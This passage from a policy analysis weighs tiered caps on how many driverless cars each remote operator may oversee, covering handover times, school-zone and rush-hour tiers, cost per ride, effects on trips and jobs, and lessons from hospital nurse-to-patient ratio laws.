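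A driver who has been in the car can feel it move and may remember the last junction, while a remote operator has only a video feed of a street that may be in another city. Seven seconds is therefore probably too short for most remote handovers. Participants in the Coventry experiment took an average of 13 seconds to respond to a car with a problem, even though those cars were already on their screens.

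The closest test of a remote assistant's work comes from the German Aerospace Center. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, asked 37 people to help a simulated shuttle turn left at a busy junction where the traffic signal had failed. With the shuttle stopped, each participant had to find a gap among oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians and press a button to clear the turn. Each trial took one to two minutes, which overstates the time needed to understand the scene because it includes waiting for a gap. But participants did 24 trials at the same junction, so they already knew the place when they made most of their decisions.

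Fog did not significantly change how long participants took to decide, but it increased collisions. They evidently did not wait longer to compensate for poor visibility. Boxes drawn around other road users made decisions slower and collisions rarer. A rule that rewarded fast handovers could therefore encourage worse ones. Any time limit should come with a check on the quality of operators' decisions, such as the share of clearances that the car's software rejected.

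Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood remote driving scenes less well with both front and rear-view feeds than with the front feed alone. In another of her experiments, people decided faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. Handover times measured at one company's desks may therefore not hold at another company's desks with different displays.

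The time needed to understand a scene also affects the cap on vehicles per operator. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz assessed whether one person could control several robots, and treated this time separately from the time spent intervening. If an operator needs 15 seconds to understand a scene and 15 to answer the question, software that halves the answering time cuts the total by only a quarter.

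### Crossing a zone before the handover ends

A car travelling at 25 km/h (16 mph), or 6.9 metres a second, crosses a 300-metre school zone in about 43 seconds.

Suppose the company begins the handover when the car enters the zone. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, detecting the change and choosing an operator takes 5 seconds, alerting that person and opening the video takes 10, understanding the scene takes 15 and confirming takes 5. The total is 35 seconds, so the new operator has charge of the car for its last 8 seconds in the zone. If the handover took a minute, the car would leave the zone before the handover finished.

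The company could start the handover earlier, since it knows the car's route. At 40 km/h, a 35-second handover would have to begin nearly 400 metres before the boundary. This solves the problem for one car but makes it worse for the control centre. If 100 cars are in such zones at any moment and each stays for 43 seconds, about 8,300 cars enter every hour. If each handover took just 30 seconds of the new operator's time, handovers alone would keep 69 people busy. Watching the 100 cars would take only 20 people at five cars per monitor, the limit Coventry University considered safe.

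Tiers for remote monitors should therefore apply to areas and hours. Between 7:45 and 8:45, for example, every car within a few streets of a school would count towards the school-zone cap, whether or not it was passing the gates. The monitors for that area would start the hour with fewer cars each and would hand cars over to one another less often. However, the stricter cap would also cover some cars that never come near a child.

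A pool of remote assistants has no such handover problem, because the cap applies only to the total number on duty. Under the consequence-based caps in the earlier example, moving 100 cars from the urban tier to the school tier required eight more operators, or one more for every 12 or 13 cars, so a single car passing a school has almost no effect on the total. The company could calculate the total every 15 minutes from the largest number of cars it expects in each tier.

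### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a tier

Live data can fluctuate around a threshold. Suppose the urban-peak tier applies whenever average traffic speed falls below 24 km/h, and successive five-minute readings are 26, 23, 25, 22, 25, 23, 27 and 29 km/h. The area would change tier six times in 35 minutes. Operators would keep handing cars to one another, and an inspector could hardly tell which cap applied at a given moment.

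Engineers solve the same problem in thermostats by using two thresholds. The area could enter the stricter tier when speed fell below 24 km/h and leave only when it rose above 28 km/h. With the same readings, it would enter at 23 km/h, leave at 29 km/h and change tier only twice. Requiring a minimum stay in a tier, such as 30 minutes, would reduce switching further.

Entry to the stricter tier should normally be quicker than exit, because entering too early leaves some operators idle for a while, while leaving too early may mean calling them back after they have taken on other cars. But a wide gap between the thresholds could keep an area in the stricter tier long after traffic had cleared. Austin's request that cars stay away for at least an hour works like a minimum stay. Under California's messages, an official decides when to exit, which makes sense for a fire because a drop in requests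 would not show that it was out.

### How air traffic control divides its work

Air traffic controllers have long dealt with changing workloads by adjusting the area each person covers. They divide the airspace into sectors, and a controller or small team handles all the aircraft in each one. A supervisor can merge several sectors when traffic is light at night, then split them and bring in more controllers as it builds in the morning. Flight plans make most of these changes predictable.

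The United States also has something close to a context-dependent cap in air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration sets a number of aircraft for each sector, called the Monitor Alert Parameter, and its software alerts staff when it predicts that traffic will exceed that number. The starting value depends on how long flights usually spend in the sector and is lower where they cross quickly. This suits air traffic control because controllers must accept each aircraft from one sector and pass it to the next. The same work would overwhelm remote monitors in a school zone that takes 43 seconds to cross.

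The number is not a strict limit. Staff may split the sector, reroute flights, delay departures or decide that the controller can manage. A cap on vehicles per operator could work similarly, with an early warning below the legal maximum to give the company time to act.

When one air traffic controller replaces another, the newcomer studies the traffic and then receives a briefing from a checklist. The two make clear when responsibility passes, and the outgoing controller checks that nothing important was left out. This handover takes far longer than most cars spend outside a school, but controllers do it once for the whole sector, not for each aircraft. Remote monitors could also hand over by area, splitting a large one at 7:30, before the school traffic begins. Controllers train on particular sectors, so a replacement already knows the airspace. Training monitors on particular neighbourhoods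 could shorten their handovers, though fewer of them could then cover for one another.

The comparison with air traffic control is weaker for remote assistants. An air traffic controller directs every aircraft in a sector, while a remote assistant deals only with cars that request help. A control centre can also have a car stop, which a controller cannot do with an aircraft in flight.

### When no operator is free

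A company that cannot staff the stricter tier has to reduce the work or the number of cars. It can reroute cars, delay their dispatch, slow them down or stop them, but each option moves the risk somewhere else.

Rerouting keeps a car out of the stricter tier if another road is available. A one-kilometre detour at 25 km/h adds less than two and a half minutes. But if all the cars take the same detour, they may crowd a side street or pass another school. A car taking a child to the school cannot avoid it.

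Delaying dispatch adds no traffic, so it is usually the safest choice. But it leaves passengers at the kerb, possibly at night or in bad weather, and some will travel another way that may be less safe. It also works slowly. If trips last 15 minutes and start at evenly spaced times, half the cars will still be carrying passengers seven and a half minutes after dispatch stops.

Slowing down gives a car more time to react. Going from 25 to 15 km/h cuts its braking distance by almost two-thirds, but crossing the 300-metre zone then takes 72 seconds instead of 43. With the same number of cars arriving per minute, 67 percent more would be in the zone at any moment. If each car requests help at the same hourly rate, requests from the zone would also rise by 67 percent, just when operators were short. On a fast road, a slow car could also cause a crash behind it.

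Stopping cars should be the last resort, except when a car cannot safely continue. A stopped car may still need an operator to get it moving again, so stopping many cars can lengthen the queue for operators that the company was trying to shorten. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, and it demanded a solution from the companies (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). If cars have to stop, they need parking places chosen in advance, away from fire stations, bus stops and ambulance routes.

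From July 2028, California will also require companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote support, except when a wider network failure cuts off the car. A company would then have to delay dispatching cars before it ran out of operators, because a queue of requests would already break the rule.

### School opening during the morning peak

The hardest scheduled hour comes when schools open during the morning rush. Suppose a service has 300 cars on the road. At 6:30, 100 are on freeways and 200 are on quiet city streets. With a cap of 50 cars per operator on freeways and an assumed cap of 40 on quiet streets, the service needs 2 + 5 = 7 operators. By 8:00, 100 cars are still on freeways, but 100 are in peak city traffic and 100 are near schools, so the service needs 24 operators under the consequence-based caps.

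The company has to schedule the 17 additional operators in advance, because a live trigger at 8:00 could not produce them. It can do this because its forecast includes both the rush and the school day. If half the schools opened at 8:00 and half at 9:00, with the same traffic, 50 cars would be in the school-zone tier at a time and the company would need only 20 operators. A company serving several time zones could also have the same operators cover one city's school opening and then another's, if they were trained for both.

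Applying the stricter of the two caps may leave too few operators for a school on a congested street. That cap gives 15 operators for 100 cars, but it assumes only the four requests an hour that cars make near schools. If peak traffic adds its own two requests, the same cars make six an hour, and the queueing calculation gives 19 operators, or about five cars each. The right cap would then be stricter than either tier's. The rates may not add up, because a car stuck in traffic meets fewer new situations. A regulator would need request data from congested school streets to know.

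Suppose an official unexpectedly closes the streets around a fire at 8:10, and 20 cars inside the area all request directions. At the request rates behind the original caps, about nine of the 24 operators are busy on average, leaving 15 free. If each request takes a minute, operators can answer 15 cars within a minute and the other five within about two. The tiered caps would leave enough operators free for this, but not for a citywide power cut.

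The fallbacks are weakest at the same hour because the side streets are full, many passengers are going to the schools, and a stopped car may block a bus. Delaying dispatch is the best option left, but it takes several minutes to have much effect. The company should therefore check at about 7:40 whether all 24 operators have logged in, and delay trips to school streets if they have not.

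## What caps cost in money and trips

In the school-opening example, the company needed 17 more operators at 8:00 than at 6:30. It has to pay them, and passengers will probably cover part of their wages through higher fares. A simple division gives the cost of any cap:

operator cost per vehicle-hour = hourly labour cost / vehicles per operator

Assuming an operator costs $30 an hour, including benefits and payroll taxes, tightening the cap from 40 vehicles per operator to 20 raises the labour cost per vehicle-hour from 75 cents to $1.50. Tightening it from 5 to 3 raises that cost from $6 to $10. A regulator who doesn't know whether operators can safely handle 20 vehicles or 40 can therefore choose 20 at little expense, but would need much stronger evidence to choose 3 over 5.

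### The cost per ride

At $30 an hour, the 70 assistants that Waymo kept on duty around the clock in February 2026 would cost $352,800 a week, or 88 cents for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. The table applies the same calculation to stricter caps.

| Vehicles per operator | Operators on duty if all 3,000 vehicles are in service | Cost per ride, all vehicles in service | Cost per ride, moving vehicles only |
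|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (February 2026) | 70 | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| 5 | 600 | $7.56 | $3.00 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $12.60 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 3,000 | $37.80 | $15.00 |

The $7.56 and $12.60 figures are upper bounds because they count every vehicle as in service at all hours. The figures in the last column are probably too low because they use the earlier estimate of 1,190 cars moving at any moment, which leaves out cars waiting for passengers.

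Using data from the price-comparison service Obi, TaxiPoint reported median fares of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber, $12.99 for Lyft and $7.39 for Tesla's small robotaxi service in the five weeks to 1 January 2026. If Waymo passed on the whole cost of a cap of five, its median fare would rise to between $19.37 and $23.93, or 30 to 60 percent above Uber's. Some riders might accept the lower end of that range, since Waymo's early customers paid 30 to 40 percent more than they would have for conventional ride-hailing, according to Obi. A cap of three would put the fare 43 to 94 percent above Uber's.

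At the upper bound, a cap of five would cost Waymo about as much per ride as Uber pays a human driver. Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft keep between 43 and 49.5 percent of each fare, which leaves the driver $7.54 to $8.52 of the median Uber fare. The driver has to cover a car and fuel out of that money, while Waymo pays for its cars separately.

The $30 wage may be too high for Waymo. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, Futurism reported. If those in the Philippines cost $10 an hour and those in the US cost $30, the average is $20 and every figure in the table falls by a third. Seven companies answered Senator Markey, and only Waymo used overseas staff, according to Axios. The same cap would therefore cost its American competitors more per operator and give them a stronger reason to hire abroad.

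### When a driverless service stops saving money

France's transport ministry has modelled the point at which the cost of remote staff cancels the saving from removing drivers. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document that the ministry calls exploratory, compares ten automated vehicles with ten driven ones on the same service. It assumes that a remote operator earns 25 percent more than a driver and that a field worker sent out to stranded vehicles costs 50 percent more.

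With ten cars per field worker, an automated service costs 63 percent more than one with drivers if each remote operator handles one car, and 8 percent more if each handles two. It costs 11 percent less at three cars per operator, 26 percent less at five and 37 percent less at ten. A cap of three would leave a small saving for cars, but a shuttle service, which has more expensive automation, would cost 2 percent more than one with drivers.

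Field workers matter about as much as remote operators in this model. At three cars per remote operator, going from ten cars per field worker to five turns the 11 percent saving into a 1 percent loss. Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* reports that tow-truck operators who do some of this work in California receive $22 to $24 for closing a Waymo's door and $60 to $80 for a tow. A cap on remote operators does not reduce these costs.

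The ministry also calculated staffing from the vehicles' reliability. If each of the ten cars needs help once an hour, and the fleet may be halted because no operator is free only 0.01 percent of the time, the service needs four remote operators and three field workers and costs 19 percent more than a driven service. If halts are allowed 1 percent of the time, it needs two remote operators and two field workers and costs 13 percent less than a driven service. Better software that cut requests to one per car every ten hours would produce the same saving under the 0.01 percent limit.

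Chinese estimates suggest that a cap can decide whether a robotaxi makes or loses money. AutocarMax (2026), in *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”*, gives secondhand figures from the broker Shenwan Hongyuan for Baidu's Apollo Go. Labour cost 230 yuan a day for each fifth-generation car and 77 yuan for each sixth-generation car. The sixth-generation car takes in 288 yuan a day and costs 294, including labour. The second labour figure is a third of the first, which would fit one worker serving one car and then three, and the article cites a Chinese limit of three vehicles per remote operator. If staffing did change that way, a limit of two would raise the daily loss per car from 6 yuan to 44, and a limit of ten would turn it into a profit of 48 yuan.

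The cost of a cap per ride also depends on how many rides each vehicle gives. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) presents a cost model built from company documents, observations of working services and interviews with 27 experts. In the model, costs were highly sensitive to having fewer vehicles per worker, but utilisation and annual mileage influenced competitiveness most. Waymo's figures imply about 19 rides per vehicle per day. With twice as many, a cap of five would cost half as much per ride. Driving without passengers makes such an increase harder to achieve. Streetsblog SF (2026) reported a study in which robotaxis in California covered about 45 percent of their mileage empty, close to the share for ordinary taxis.

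### Paying for the busiest hour

A tiered scheme costs far less than a flat cap of five because its strict cap applies to only a few vehicle-hours. Suppose all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles are in service under a general cap of 40. Each school day, 300 of them fall under a school-zone cap of 5 for an hour when schools open and an hour when they close. The school-zone cap then applies to 0.6 percent of the week's vehicle-hours.

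During those two hours the company needs 60 operators for the school tier and 67.5 for the other 2,700 vehicles, or 128 in all. At other times it needs 75. Hiring the extra 53 people for only two hours a day would add 4 cents to the cost of a ride. But school opens at 8:00 and closes at around 3:00, and few people will take a job with two separate hours of work. Paying them for an eight-hour shift raises the added cost to 16 cents.

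Adding an urban-peak tier raises the maximum further. The third row of the table below assumes that 1,500 vehicles are subject to a cap of 15 per operator on weekdays from 7:00 to 9:00 a.m. and 4:00 to 6:00 p.m., with separate morning and afternoon shifts.

| Scheme | Operators in quiet hours | Operators in the busiest hour | Operator cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 everywhere | 75 | 75 | $0.95 |
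| 40, with 5 near schools | 75 | 128 | $1.10 |
| 40, with 5 near schools and 15 in peak city traffic | 75 | 190 | $1.48 |
| 5 everywhere | 600 | 600 | $7.56 |

With both tiers, the company pays for 7,120 extra hours a week but needs only about 1,785 of them. It must hire, train and provide desks for enough operators to cover the hour from 8:00 to 9:00, when both tiers apply. The weekly average does not reflect this peak, since the school tier alone raises the average number of operators required by about 4 percent but the maximum by 71 percent.

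A company could recover some of the idle time by giving these operators other work, such as reviewing incidents. The table is also based on every school opening at once, so staggered hours or sharing operators between time zones would lower the maximum. None of this would help with an irregular peak. KrASIA's account of remote support work in China gives the example of crowds leaving pop concerts in Guangzhou during the May 2026 holiday.

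The caps may burden small fleets less than large ones. The French model requires at least two remote operators for safety, so a company with ten cars already has only five cars per operator, and a school-zone cap of five would cost it nothing.

### Fewer cars or longer waits

If the company cannot hire more operators, the cap limits how many cars it can run. Its 75 operators can cover 3,000 vehicles at 40 each. When 300 of those vehicles enter the school tier, they need 60 operators, and the remaining 15 can cover only 600 vehicles elsewhere. The company would have to take 2,100 cars out of service for that hour. At Waymo's average of 0.8 rides per vehicle-hour, the city would lose about 1,670 trips, and probably more at a busy time of day.

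Alternatively, passengers could wait longer for the cars that remain. How much longer depends on whether the service had cars to spare. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than cars. It identifies three regimes, ranging from too few cars for the demand to more than enough, and the effect of removing drivers depends on the regime. A cap might therefore be harmless at noon but cause long waits during the morning rush.

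Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) ran a more detailed test on freight in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, which simulated trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. Remote drivers steered the trucks throughout every trip. When a truck finished loading or unloading, it waited in a queue if no driver was free. A driver then needed up to three minutes to take over, and had to rest after 4.5 hours of driving.

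In a nine-hour operation starting at 8:00 with about 2.2 trucks per operator (0.45 operators per truck), trucks completed more than 95 percent of the planned distance in the usual time. They waited an average of 10 to 15 minutes in each queue, and labour costs fell by 49 percent. With an earlier start and 1.7 trucks per operator, there was almost no delay. When there were too few operators, delays grew much faster than wage savings. At 3.3 trucks per operator and a 5:00 start, the average wait was about 85 minutes, and the work took 86 percent longer than with a driver in every truck.

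Freight trucks can share remote drivers because they spend so much time standing still. The average tour in the simulation lasted 7.4 hours, with only 3.7 hours of driving. While one truck unloads, its operator can drive another. A robotaxi passenger left waiting 15 minutes in a parked car for a remote driver would probably give up. Robotaxis also drive themselves and need an operator for only seconds at a time, which is why Waymo can have 43 vehicles per assistant, while three per driver caused difficulty with the Dutch trucks.

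The 49 percent saving includes only labour. Madadi and colleagues cite Dutch research that values a truck's time at 38 euros an hour, so a 15-minute queue would cost up to 9.50 euros. Some of that value is the driver's time, which a queuing truck doesn't use, but late deliveries and parking fees could add to the cost.

### Avoiding streets near schools

With caps of 5 cars per operator near schools and 40 elsewhere, one car near a school takes up as much operator capacity as eight cars elsewhere, so a company short of operators has a strong reason to refuse school trips. In the example above, it could keep all 2,700 other vehicles running and still have enough operators for 37 vehicles near schools. It would lose 263 vehicles instead of 2,100, and about 210 trips instead of 1,670.

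Some avoidance would be welcome. A car without a passenger rarely needs to pass a school at opening time, and the Waymo that drove past the stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January was empty. If 45 percent of mileage is empty, companies could move much of it to other streets with short detours.

Refusing passengers is more harmful. Pupils with disabilities, teachers and people who live beside a school would lose the service during the hours they need it. The problem grows if the tier covers every street within a few blocks, which the handover arithmetic for remote monitors supports. A regulator could require companies to report refused and delayed trips by area, or limit the share they may refuse. Otherwise, records might show few incidents near schools only because the cars had stopped going there.

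### Trips that return to human drivers

Passengers who can't get a robotaxi may take a bus or walk, but many will use a car with a human driver. If driverless cars crash less often than human-driven ones, a cap that reduces the number of driverless cars on the road could increase total injuries.

Waymo says its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas, according to Futurism. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates for the same places and types of road. They found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, including 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

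The company's own researchers chose the benchmarks and the company supplied the mileage, so those results are not independent, even though they were peer reviewed. Futurism notes that critics call the data cherry-picked and point to mistakes that a human driver wouldn't make. The cars have also driven too few miles to establish a difference in death rates. Waymo told the Senate in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over that distance would lead to only two or three deaths. An average over all streets also doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers outside a school.

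The larger driverless cars' safety advantage, the fewer trips a cap can shift to human drivers before it causes more crashes than it prevents. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 serious crashes over some large distance and driverless cars would have 100, as Waymo's figure implies. A cap that prevented a tenth of the driverless crashes would avoid 10, but moving 1.1 percent of the miles to human drivers would cancel that gain. If driverless cars had half as many crashes as human drivers, about 9 percent of the miles could move before the gain was canceled. If the two were equally safe, moving miles to human drivers would add no crashes.

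A cap may prevent fewer than a tenth of serious crashes. No operator could have prevented the Santa Monica collision, and the construction-zone incidents began with cars that didn't request help. Based on Waymo's figures, a cap that noticeably reduced service would probably do more harm than good. A cap that added 16 cents to each trip without reducing the number of trips would be much easier to defend.

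### Jobs

Some supporters of more staffing want to protect drivers' jobs. In September 2026, Minneapolis proposed requiring a human behind the wheel of every Waymo. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reported that protecting jobs was a bigger motive than safety. One person per vehicle would cost between $15 and $37.80 a ride by the earlier estimates. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* notes that moving that person to a remote centre would save money only through lower wages abroad.

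A tiered cap would protect very few jobs. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would require 5,000 drivers. In the example, the school tier creates 53 jobs, and both tiers together create 178. Even a flat cap of five vehicles per operator would create at most about 2,100 jobs, assuming four employees per desk, and some of those could be in the Philippines.

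Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a shift from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, although the remaining jobs would pay more on average. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a later study by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, published in *Systems Engineering* in 2026. They found that automation spreads some of a driver's tasks across several roles, combines others in a single job and creates new jobs to support the software. They did not estimate how many people the industry will employ. Salvador adds that the new jobs may require different skills and may not be where the displaced drivers live.

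The industry is more optimistic about jobs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, insists that robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs (Burleigh, 2026). Chamber of Progress, an industry group, estimates about 190 workers for every 1,000 driverless vehicles built and deployed each year (cited in Fortune China, 2026). Even with manufacturing and repair included, that is far below the number of drivers working in 1,000 busy taxis.

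Evidence that robotaxis are displacing ride-hailing drivers is weak so far. The share of online time that drivers spend carrying passengers fell 2.5 percent in cities with robotaxis and 2.1 percent nationally, Quartz reported, using data from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings. Gridwise said it could not attribute the change to robotaxis. A study involving Tunay Tunca of the University of Maryland also found little immediate threat to drivers, partly because robotaxi companies have to build new cars to expand, WTOP (2026) reported.

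The labour side has a better argument about the costs that companies leave to others. Theresa Rutherford, president of the Californian union local SEIU 1021, said in its *SB 1246 advances* that "First responders should not be roadside assistance to AV corporations’ fleets". When a police officer has to move a stalled robotaxi, the public pays for work that the company's own staff could have done. The per-ride figures above leave out that expense, so they overstate the net cost to society of extra operators who would prevent it. A fine for each blocked emergency crew would charge the company directly for the harm and let it decide whether more operators or better software would be the cheaper way to prevent another.

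## What tiered staffing ratios did in hospitals

No robotaxi company has worked under tiered caps, so the costs above are estimates. California has imposed such caps on hospitals since January 2004, limiting the number of patients per nurse more strictly where patients are sicker. Researchers have studied what happened to staffing, deaths and costs.

### The limits for each ward

*Nursing Service Staff* (2003), the text of the regulation, includes these maximums:

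| Ward or patient | Patients per nurse, 2004 | Patients per nurse, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, critical trauma | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency department, other critical patients | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency department, everyone else | 4 | 4 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and a general ward) | 4 | 3 |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 5 | 4 |
| General medical and surgical | 6 | 5 (from 2005) |
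| Psychiatric | 6 | 6 |

The limits apply at all times, and a hospital may not average them over a shift. Only nurses giving direct care count toward the ratio. The count excludes the nurse who assesses new arrivals in the emergency department, much as a cap on vehicles per operator could exclude Waymo's event response team.

California's ratios came partly from negotiation. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the legislature passed the law in 1999 and the state health department then held two years of hearings. Two nurses' unions and the hospitals' association each proposed ratios. The department published its own draft in January 2002 and the final ratios that summer. It also drew on research, but in 1996 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the federal government, had found too little evidence to support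 any specific ratio. A regulator choosing caps for remote operators today would have similarly little evidence for any specific number.

Most tiers are set by the type of ward, but in the emergency department they are set by the patient's condition. Eight ordinary patients there need two nurses. If two of the eight become critical, those two need one nurse and the other six still need two, so the department needs a third nurse even though no patient has arrived or moved. This is the closest hospital equivalent to a driverless car whose surroundings change.

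Besides meeting the ratio, a hospital must have registered nurses assess what each patient needs, and must add staff above the minimum when patients are sicker, need complicated equipment or cannot look after themselves. A committee, at least half of it nurses who give direct care, reviews the assessment system every year. Researchers have still not settled how to turn such assessments into the right number of nurses, according to *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a review of the research.

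Tiers also need clear boundaries. A hospital cannot escape a limit by renaming a ward, but some wards are hard to classify. In *AFL 08 07*, a letter about rehabilitation units, the California Department of Public Health left each hospital to determine whether its unit counted as specialty care, with four patients per nurse, or as a general ward, with five. A unit with 20 patients would need five nurses as specialty care but four as a general ward. Limits on remote operators would raise a similar classification question where a school sits beside a freeway ramp.

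### More nurses, but disputed gains in safety

The best-known result in favour of California's staffing mandate comes from *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010), which used a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On general wards, Californian nurses averaged 4.8 patients each, compared with 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. The researchers matched the nurses' workloads to hospital records for 1.1 million surgical patients. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13 percent higher odds of death within 30 days in California, 10 percent in New Jersey and 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They estimated that with Californian staffing levels, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer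 surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer.

Those percentages are predictions. The researchers had no data from before the law, so they could not measure whether deaths fell after it. Surgical mortality was just under 1 percent in all three states, though their patients differed.

Cook and colleagues did have data from before the law. They followed the general wards of 294 Californian hospitals and measured "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, who die. The table compares 2000–2002 with 2005–2006.

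| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The law evidently changed staffing, because the hospitals furthest from meeting the new limit added the most nurses. But their failure-to-rescue rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, less than the 3.3-point fall in hospitals whose staffing hardly changed. A fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect of the added nurses, but the estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

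Two later studies found a little more. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared changes in California with changes in 12 states that had no such law. Failure to rescue fell significantly more in some California hospitals, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some of them, and two other measures didn't change significantly. *Using Minimum Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Spetz, Harless and colleagues, 2013) tested six safety measures in California and found that only one improved as hospitals added registered nurses.

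The evidence from Queensland, Australia, is clearer. The state introduced ratios in 27 public hospitals in July 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 28 hospitals that treated similar patients but had no ratios. Two years later, the adjusted odds of death within 30 days had fallen by 11 percent in the hospitals with ratios. They had risen by 7 percent in the others, but that change was not statistically significant. Readmissions rose only in the hospitals without ratios.

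Queensland's rule is looser than California's. It requires an average of four patients per nurse during the day and seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*, results presentation). The strongest evidence for nurse ratios therefore comes from a rule that allows averaging across a ward, so it doesn't show that a limit has to hold at every moment.

### Why the studies disagree

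Selection accounts for part of the disagreement. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better equipment and managers, so comparing hospitals at one point in time can attribute the effects of those advantages to nurse staffing. Cook and colleagues found the usual correlation between more patients per nurse and more deaths, but it disappeared when they looked at staffing changes caused by the law. Selection can also hide a benefit of more nurses, because hospitals assign more nurses to patients who are more likely to die.

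Other changes at the same time complicate the before-and-after studies. Failure to rescue was falling in every group of Californian hospitals, and in at least the best-staffed group the limit was not the cause. If the best-staffed hospitals were improving unusually fast, they would make the others' gains look small. Queensland's comparison group helps with this problem, but the state did not choose the 27 hospitals at random. McHugh and colleagues estimated that one fewer patient per nurse cut the odds of death by 7 percent. At that rate, the 11 percent fall would have taken about 1.6 fewer patients per nurse, so unless staffing improved that much, something else probably contributed.

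The studies also measured outcomes and workloads differently. Aiken and colleagues reported a failure-to-rescue rate of about 3 percent and Cook and colleagues one of about 17 percent, because they defined complications differently. Aiken and colleagues took workloads from nurses' accounts of their last shift, while Cook and colleagues used hospitals' annual totals of hours worked, which can hide nights when staffing was dangerously low.

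Recorded bedsores can be a misleading outcome measure. Between 2000 and 2006 the recorded rate rose in the hospitals with the fewest patients per nurse, even though their failure-to-rescue rate fell. Cook and colleagues think nurses there had become more careful about recording sores, most of which patients already had on arrival, so the researchers abandoned the measure.

The studies show convincingly that ratios add nurses where staffing was low. The Queensland results give good reason to think that the extra nurses can save lives, though the state's health department helped pay for the study and fewer than a third of the nurses surveyed replied. The before-and-after evidence from California is much weaker. Cook and colleagues suggest that extra nurses may help only alongside other improvements, which would fit both results.

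### Cost and staff mix

Reiter, Harless and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation and the Financial Performance of California Hospitals*, compared 203 Californian hospitals with 407 in 12 other states. They divided the hospitals into quarters by their staffing levels before California's staffing law. Relative to hospitals in the other states, Californian hospitals' operating expenses rose significantly in all but the best-staffed quarter. Their operating margins fell significantly in the two middle quarters but not in the worst-staffed one, where the researchers had expected the largest effect.

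California hospitals were also preparing to strengthen or replace buildings at risk in an earthquake. Reiter and colleagues adjusted for local earthquake risk but could not observe what each hospital spent on this work. *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*, from the Healthforce Center at UCSF, found no relationship between the ratios and the general decline in margins after the law. In Queensland, McHugh and colleagues calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

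A robotaxi company could not count on savings like those, because much of the harm from a stalled car falls on other drivers and emergency crews. Remote operators are also a relatively smaller expense than nurses. Reiter and colleagues cite an estimate that nursing accounts for 30 percent of hospital spending, while Waymo's assistants cost about 5 percent of its median fare by the earlier estimate. A mild cap would therefore strain a robotaxi company less than the ratios strained hospitals, but a cap of three vehicles per operator could strain it more.

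California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* reported that hospitals mainly hired registered nurses to fill the new posts. Many people had expected them to hire licensed vocational nurses, who have less training and are allowed to make up half of the nurses on most wards. Hospitals made some of the savings by cutting back on workers whom the ratios didn't cover. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 34 percent of Californian nurses reported less use of unlicensed care staff, and 27 percent reported less support from people such as cleaners and clerks. A company under a cap on vehicles per remote operator might likewise cut the field crews who retrieve stranded cars, which could leave the streets worse off.

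Reiter and colleagues cite reports that some hospitals closed units after the ratios took effect. In December 2025, California issued emergency ratios for psychiatric hospitals. The hospitals' association warned that its members would close beds rather than risk fines, according to Figueroa in *Nursing & Healthcare News*, while a nurses' union complained that the rules let hospitals fill half the required posts with less qualified staff. Robotaxi companies could similarly meet a ratio by keeping their vehicles off school streets.

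### Breaks, surges and waivers

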